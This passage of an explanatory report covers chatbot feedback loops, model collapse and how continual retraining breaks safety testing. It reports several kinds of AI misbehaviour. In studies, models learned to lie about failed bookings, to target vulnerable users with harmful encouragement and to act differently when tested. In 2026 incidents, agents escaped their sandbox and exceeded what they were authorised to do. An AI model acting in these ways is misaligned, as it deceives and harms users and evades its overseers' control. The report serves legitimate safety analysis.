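In simulations of the one-variable case, the greedy schedule did better when the model had little influence on the data, and the lazy one did better when that influence was strong (ε near 1). A simulation of a bank whose applicants altered their details to get loans showed the same pattern. The greedy developer does worse under strong influence because its data shifts after every step. In the analysis, this reduces the effective curvature from γ to γ − εβ, so with γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.9, only a tenth of the curvature is left. The lazy developer fits each batch with the full curvature γ because the data stays the same until the next release.

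These results depend on the number of examples per release, not the number of days between releases. Cursor's Tab received 25 to 33 million requests between updates, so even a two-hour cycle is lazy by this definition. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a fast commercial cycle is unstable. It does suggest that a developer whose users react strongly should learn thoroughly from one version before releasing the next.

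### Why the theory doesn't fit language models

Strong convexity requires a single best setting of the weights, and neural networks have many. Swapping two of a network's internal units along with their connections leaves every output the same, so the two settings have equal error. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity, but only by changing the assumption about how the data changes with the model.

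The theory also assumes that releasing the same model at two different times would produce the same data. Chatbot users remember earlier versions, try rival products and learn new ways to write prompts, so GPT-4o would have drawn different conversations in 2026 than in 2024. The retraining rule minimises the same error every time, but developers also change the base model, the reward and the choice of data between releases. They don't publish any measure of ε either.

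According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the three conditions fails. A chatbot may still settle, but the theory can't predict whether it will.

### Training on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The team trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new model.

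In one scenario, the user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to question whether the user should travel at all. In another, users wanted encouragement for harmful plans such as violence or drug use, and the model learned to give it. The model also learned to agree with extreme political views, and to leave out the risks when an undecided user asked for advice. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

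Most people would presumably object to such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first kind of harmful encouragement test with a mixed group of users. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from details in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else proper advice.

A model can learn to target only vulnerable users because doing so earns more reward. Suppose vulnerable users, who make up 2 per cent of the total, give 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a good one, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good answers earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while giving harmful answers only to the vulnerable users earns 1. The problem is also hard to notice, because about 98 of every 100 randomly chosen conversations would look fine. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had about 500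 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2 per cent of them would have been ten million people.

The team tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, however, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

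Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When the safety examples were included, some scores improved, but the model still encouraged harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. When a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by claiming the advice would benefit the user.

All of these experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. Llama-3-8B was also far less capable than current commercial models, though harmful behaviour increased in Google's Gemma 2 models too, including one with 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from real users that thumbs ratings can contribute to flattery that pre-release tests miss. The evidence for the more serious result, that a model can learn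 to single out vulnerable people, still comes only from simulations.

Users' shared liking for praise doesn't average out in a large batch of ratings the way ordinary noise does. Users can also deliberately distort feedback to push a model towards behaviour they want.

### Signs of a loop in real conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for a loop on a larger scale, in which chatbots learn people's opinions, repeat them to users and then learn them again. Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 people. Each person treats the adviser's view as independent evidence, although it already includes that person's own view, so everyone counts the same evidence more than once. If the adviser gives people's views a trust of λ₁ and they give its view a trust of λ₂, the group becomes locked into a false belief when

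(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, two trust values slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, so a large group doesn't automatically lead to lock-in. In a simulation with 100 agents and an adviser, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano, opinions on four disputed topics moved towards one extreme.

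The team then examined WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that several of the training studies used. They sorted 5.4 million concepts from about a year of users' messages into a tree of related ideas, then calculated how closely related the concepts in a set of messages were. The diversity score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main tests covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most connected with morality, politics or religion.

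Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. The team also checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the three dates when the site switched to a new model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change would suggest that the new version was responsible. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates, but other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for the last GPT-3.5 switch.

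A separate analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for who they were, the language they used and how long they had been using the site. All six variants of this analysis linked new model versions to lower diversity, but the link was statistically significant in only two.

Even a real change in the trend wouldn't prove that a model had learned opinions from users and fed them back. People might ask about a narrower range of subjects because a new version was better at certain tasks, even if it had never trained on user conversations. The team can't explain the drops and calls the evidence preliminary. A company could test the idea by randomly assigning users to models trained with or without recent conversations, then comparing what each group wrote over the following months.

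### Training on model-written text

If a developer trains the next model to imitate the answers in its chat logs, it is training on text that an earlier model wrote. Averaged over every possible answer, this training would leave the weights unchanged, as the calculation in the previous section showed, but a developer has only a finite sample. If a model uses an expression once in 10,000 answers, there is about a 61 per cent chance that it won't appear in a sample of 5,000. The next model then has no example of it to learn from. Over many generations, such losses can make a model's output worse and less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

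The result depends heavily on whether the older data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of stories as large as the original. The team trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all the earlier ones.

When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models' error on test stories rose with each generation. By the tenth generation, one model wrote, "When she finished eating it, she tasted it all up." When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. A replacement collection that grew at the same rate as the accumulated one still made the models worse, though more slowly, so size alone does not explain the difference.

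The experiment showed the value of keeping a fixed original source. It didn't compare human and machine writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories. Results for other kinds of data were less clear. An image model trained on accumulated pictures of faces still got slightly worse and stopped producing some details, such as glasses.

A simple linear model explains the difference. Suppose each generation adds one unit of squared error when it trains on the original amount of new data. If the data is replaced each time, these units add up. If the replacement set grows so that generation i has i times as much data, that generation adds only 1/i of a unit. If the data accumulates instead, the new material is 1/i of the total, so it adds 1/i² of a unit.

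| Generations | Replaced, same size | Replaced, growing size | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

The last column never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for the linear case. The proof doesn't automatically apply to large language models, but it matches the pattern they found in small ones.

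Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. As model-written text accumulates, the share of real data falls towards zero. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on the dispute, some researchers hold that collapse continues unless nearly all the synthetic text is removed. The paper argues that keeping a minimum share of real data can prevent collapse, but proofs that this works don't show that it is necessary. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Some researchers use the term for any lasting loss of quality, while Gerstgrasser's team reserves it for error that keeps growing. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable only when developers train exclusively on synthetic data.

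Developers don't keep logged answers at random, however. They may favour the ones users liked, which can improve a model but also narrow it. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are flattering, users see two answers at a time, and they choose the flattering one in 60 per cent of mixed pairs. If p is the current share of flattering answers and the developer trains only on the winners, the next share is

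p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = p + 0.2p(1 − p)

A modest preference for one style is enough to raise its share from 50 per cent to 55 in one round and to about 89 in ten.

If half of each training set instead comes from a fixed collection in which half the answers are flattering, the share settles at about 55 per cent. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a more general version in which users also come to prefer what they see most. They prove that when a developer trains only on users' choices, one kind of output with a large enough early advantage takes over, and users' preferences shift to match it. If the developer mixes in enough fixed reference data, the system reaches the same mixture of outputs wherever it starts. That mixture depends on the reference data, so the developer has to choose the data carefully. The team's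 experiments with small image and text models agreed with the theory.

AI agents that make choices for their users could add to the problem. *LLM Biases* (2026) models a developer that trains on logs mixing users' own choices with choices shaped by an agent, and finds that retraining makes the model's choices more concentrated. If a travel-booking agent usually picks the same hotel chain, for instance, the logs will make that chain look more popular than it would be if people chose for themselves.

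### What a shorter cycle changes

A shorter cycle fits more rounds of retraining into the same time. In the example with ε = 1.2, compliments rose from 10 to 74 in four rounds. That would take 224 days at one round every 56 days, but could take 20 hours with a five-hour cycle. Users' tastes probably change much more slowly than that, so they would react less within each short round. But if users already like flattery, the model can move towards it quickly even if their tastes stay the same.

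Fast updates also reach users before anyone has much experience with them. If a developer releases one update a month and 5 per cent of updates are harmful, it will release an average of 0.6 harmful updates a year. If each stays in use for five days, users get three bad days a year. If the developer instead updates daily, and each update makes a thirtieth of the change and carries a thirtieth of the risk, there will still be about 0.6 harmful updates a year, but catching them within a day would reduce the total to 0.6 bad days. If each daily update is as risky as a monthly one, however, users will get about 18 bad days a year, even if each harmful update lasts only a day.

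A small update is probably less risky than a large one, but its effects can be harder to see. If each update makes a model 2 per cent more flattering, the model will be 49 per cent more flattering after 20 updates, although comparing each version with the previous one shows only a 2 per cent increase. The flattery in GPT-4o was easier to notice because it increased so much at once.

Frequent releases give a developer earlier evidence of mistakes. In the earlier example, with one release every 56 days, a problem that users first noticed in one version took 112 days to fix through new training. A developer with a cycle of a few hours could change the reward and release a corrected model the same day. But someone still has to notice the mistake, and Composer's needless questions reached customers before Cursor's engineers changed the reward.

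When an update has an obvious fault, the developer can reverse it without retraining. OpenAI still had the older GPT-4o checkpoint and returned users to it about five days after the rollout began. The speed of that reversal depended on how soon OpenAI recognised the problem and how quickly it could switch versions, not on its usual release interval.

Restoring the old weights doesn't remove the data collected in the meantime. People talked to the flattering GPT-4o for several days and rated its answers, and those ratings could influence a later model if OpenAI trained on them. OpenAI didn't say in either of its accounts of the incident whether it excluded them.

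## Testing models that change: how evaluation and update speed limit each other

Safety testing depends on a saved, unchanging model, as did OpenAI's return to an older GPT-4o. A tester examines one set of weights, and the result is useful because customers later get the same weights. If a developer changes the weights often, it has less time to test each version, and thorough testing delays the next one.

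### What a test result covers

A government institute receives a copy of a model from the developer, tests it, and reports what it can do and what risks it poses. The developer then releases the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that this works only because the released model is the same as the one tested.

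A test result can become outdated even if the model's weights stay the same, because a new tool or better instructions may let the model do things it couldn't do in the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on capabilities that could cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage, therefore treats a single measurement as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

A model's name doesn't always identify its weights either. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 also became more cautious, with the share of sensitive questions it answered falling from 21 to 5 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became less cautious, and its share rose from 2 to 8 per cent.

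A lower score doesn't always mean that a model has lost an ability. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. These models are very old now, but one name can still cover several versions of a model. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 without renaming it, so a test result for that model needs a date as well as a name.

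### How results could expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative post describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from users. Its weights change whenever someone accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, customers are using a model that nobody has tested. The post gives three hypothetical ways it might have become less safe.

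The first is capability drift. CodeBot gets better at exploiting software vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. The post gives no example of a deployed model that learned a dangerous skill this way. Cursor's live training of Composer produced gains of only a few per cent on most of its measures, which suggests that ordinary feedback adds skill slowly. But a small gain could matter if a model was already close to a dangerous level when it passed its test.

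CodeBot could also become less willing to refuse. Users who object to a refusal are often honest professionals, so a model trained on their satisfaction may learn to give in. The problem is probably worse than the post suggests, because a criminal who gets help is also satisfied, and the people harmed by the answer aren't in the conversation to rate it. Liu and colleagues found that some users in real logs praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules.

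Much more evidence supports this second route, although it comes from deliberate fine-tuning rather than live learning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Training the model on a harmless, general collection of instructions and answers also raised the share of harmful requests it complied with, from about 6 per cent to 32.

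Training on one kind of task can change behaviour elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Training on code that users accept could carry a similar risk, since users don't notice every flaw. The result doesn't show that Composer has changed in this way, because every training example in the experiment was flawed, whereas a coding product's data would contain mostly acceptable code.

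Catastrophic forgetting can erase safety training as well as other skills. The closest evidence to CodeBot's situation comes from Williams and colleagues' work with simulated users. Nobody has published a comparable measurement from a commercial product that learns from real users.

The third route is that CodeBot learns to recognise tests and behaves more carefully during them. Models can do this even if they don't learn while deployed. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. A model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it, but Cassano has said that Cursor's model sometimes does. Frozen models' results may therefore be misleading from the first day, which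 weakens the comparison with them.

The post also warns that constant testing could backfire, because the model would learn from the tests too. A developer could avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. Cursor already tests each saved checkpoint of Composer before release. The full argument applies to a model whose weights change with every conversation, and the post estimates that frontier models are still far from that.

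### Ways to keep a result valid

The post suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state, logging what it learns, separating the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety, and replacing one-time approval with continuous monitoring. It says that none of these ideas is fully developed.

Small losses of safety can add up unnoticed, as in the earlier example of flattery, so a developer should measure drift from the last fully tested version. Random error makes the losses even harder to spot. Suppose a model initially refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by 0.2 points. If testers use a fresh set of 1,000 harmful requests each time, chance alone can shift the difference between two results by about 1.2 points, enough to hide the effect of a single update. After ten updates, or about two days on a five-hour cycle, the refusal rate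 has fallen to 96 per cent and the model gives twice as many harmful answers as it did originally. A comparison with the original version would probably reveal this change.

It also matters where the developer looks. Suppose it measures the average KL divergence between the current model and the tested one over ordinary requests, of which one in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon. If the model's chance of complying with that request rises from 1 to 90 per cent, and we count only whether it complies, the divergence there is

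0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8

The increase averages only about 0.0004 across all requests. A harmless change of style could easily produce a larger increase because it affects every answer. A useful limit therefore has to include dangerous requests as a separate group.

Logs would help investigators after an incident, but a record of billions of tokens doesn't by itself show which conversation caused a fault. Separating the learning parts from the safety parts is difficult too. Even if the original weights are frozen and only a small LoRA adapter learns, the adapter can override the safety training held in those weights. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) trained such an adapter in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, and the model then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

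The post suggests examining the internal features of learning models to check them with less work. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. The post acknowledges that current methods describe a fixed model and can't yet follow such features through training.

OpenAI has begun a limited form of continuous outside monitoring. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get access to model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

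This is much closer to the proposal in the Oxford post than a single audit before release would be. But Apollo's part is a pilot in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

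### When an update needs a new test

The OpenAI framework applies to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't cover. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release externally, as well as "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A distilled model is a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one. According to a footnote, fine-tuned versions of a model below the "High" risk level ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability.

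This leaves a gap, because a developer may have to test a small update to find out whether it has unexpectedly increased the model's capabilities. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. The rule also focuses on capability, so it may not cover an update that made a model more flattering or more willing to help with minor crimes. The framework is dated 15 April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

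In the same framework, OpenAI wrote that it needed automated evaluations suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check them. Automated tests can run on every version, but they measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. A new model that was dangerous in a way the stand-ins didn't capture could pass until the next deep dive.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company intends to follow the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update its safety report on a model if it has reason to believe the grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold, for example because capabilities "materially change through further post-training". It will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if capabilities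 haven't materially changed since the last one, if the model is "considered similarly safe or safer", or if a more capable model is less than a month away.

A series of small updates could stay below the first of these thresholds for a while, because each might not be material on its own. The six-month review should catch their combined effect, because it compares the model with the last report rather than with the previous version. OpenAI would release about three versions between reviews at its average interval of 56 days, and a developer on a five-hour cycle would release nearly 900. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

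The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and these mention systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the documentation. This could allow a long series of updates, as long as the system changes only in the ways the provider planned. That would be hard to guarantee for a language model learning from whatever its users say.

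Another threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that they take on a provider's duties if they use more than a third as much computing as the original training did. By Cursor's estimate, the Kimi K2.5 base accounted for a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, so Cursor used about three times as much as the original training, well above the threshold. A single five-hour update would fall far below it.

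Some policies count accumulated changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements, even if no single improvement was large. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a family of models become subject to a waiting period once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete one. Many small updates would eventually cross that threshold, but developers would have to keep measuring capability to detect it.

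### How safety work lengthened the cycle in 2026

Testing used to come mostly at the end of development. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that companies now also test models while building them, so a problem can stop a training run as well as a release.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its rules and set them out on 18 November in a post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's path into research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the post.

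During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models off the internet and monitors all their output. Before employees can use one for ordinary work, the company tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. It also replays records of past Codex sessions to see how the new model behaves. Public release requires more safety tests, including automated attacks, and the most capable models also need outside testing. Staff also review warnings from internal use.

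The last check takes time as well as effort, because employees have to use a model for a while before it can produce many warnings. OpenAI hasn't said how long each stage takes. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI accepts that the measures slow its releases but argues that they let it proceed with more confidence.

The time involved is better known for the interruptions of 2026:

| Interruption | Dates | Length |
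|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models planned for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Not stated |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Next Astra version on 17 November |
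| Anthropic delays pre-training of new advanced models | Not stated | Six weeks |

Anthropic said its delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

The September stop happened because an agent in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. The company then spent 11 days finding the cause and adding blocks in two independent layers. It has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This control will limit the damage from a similar escape but won't shorten the investigation.

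An 11-day pause that holds up a version already in training adds 11 days to L, the time from closing the data to release. In the earlier example, with releases every 56 days and L at 90 days, the average feedback delay would rise from 118 days to 129. Other versions may not be affected. OpenAI released both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol during the September stop, presumably because they were already finished.

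The August pause also has no obvious effect on the release dates. GPT-6 Astra had the shortest gap between cutoff and release of the four OpenAI models compared earlier. The pause may have affected later models instead, or Astra might have come out sooner without the pause.

Testing more clearly delayed updates when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release it in October, but internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Astra's users got GPT-6.2 instead, 75 days after the original Astra. An October release would have come 28 to 58 days after the original, so improvements intended for GPT-6.1 arrived 17 to 47 days late, if GPT-6.2 included them.

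Monitoring uses computing power even when nothing goes wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead at about 20 per cent. If that applied to a whole training run and OpenAI had no spare machines, a 50-day run would take about 60 days.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence like those used in aviation. Developers would then need to justify continuing the training as well as releasing the resulting model.

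Longer reviews don't guarantee safer models. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement under pressure to let development continue, and companies might gain approval for carrying on as before. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view, since a test stopped a commercially important release. But one example doesn't show that reviews would stop a model whose faults were harder to see.

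### The case for fast updates

A slow cycle also leaves known faults in place. If a developer discovers a new way to get past a model's refusals the day after a release, waiting for the next scheduled version could leave users exposed for two months. Returning to an older checkpoint doesn't help if every version has the same weakness. A filter or a change to the system prompt may work within hours, as OpenAI's prompt change partly did for GPT-4o, but neither removes the fault from the weights.

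Fast updates can make the cause of bad behavior easier to find, because if a model starts behaving badly after one small change, there are few possible causes. Real use also reveals problems that tests miss, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery.

How long to test a correction depends on what it fixes and what it might break. Let a be the daily cost of leaving the known fault in place, q the chance that the new version contains another serious fault, and H the damage that fault would do if it reached users. Assume that after X days of testing, a share e^(−X/τ) of such faults remains undiscovered. The expected cost is

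aX + qHe^(−X/τ)

and it is lowest when

X = τ ln(qH/(aτ))

as long as that is above zero. With τ = 5 days, q = 5 per cent and H = $10 million, a minor fault that costs $10,000 a day justifies about 11 or 12 days of testing. A fault costing $100,000 a day justifies none, so the developer should release the correction at once. If the new version could cause $1 billion of damage, however, the best test takes about 23 days even for the urgent fault. The figures are invented, and the formula assumes that testing eventually finds everything, which it doesn't. It does explain why a company might reasonably update a code editor several times a day but hold back a model capable of serious cyberattacks.

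annawang's proposal makes a similar distinction. Before employees could use a more capable model for anything except safety testing, the developer would register a fingerprint of its exact weights with an auditor and wait at least 10 days, possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or withdraw that permission.

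If a developer produced a checkpoint every five hours and each had to wait 10 days for testing, 48 checkpoints would be in testing at any time, and no checkpoint could reflect the previous 10 days of user conversations by the time it was released. The developer could instead submit one checkpoint every 10 days, but then the average wait for a correction would be about 15 days, even if training took no time.
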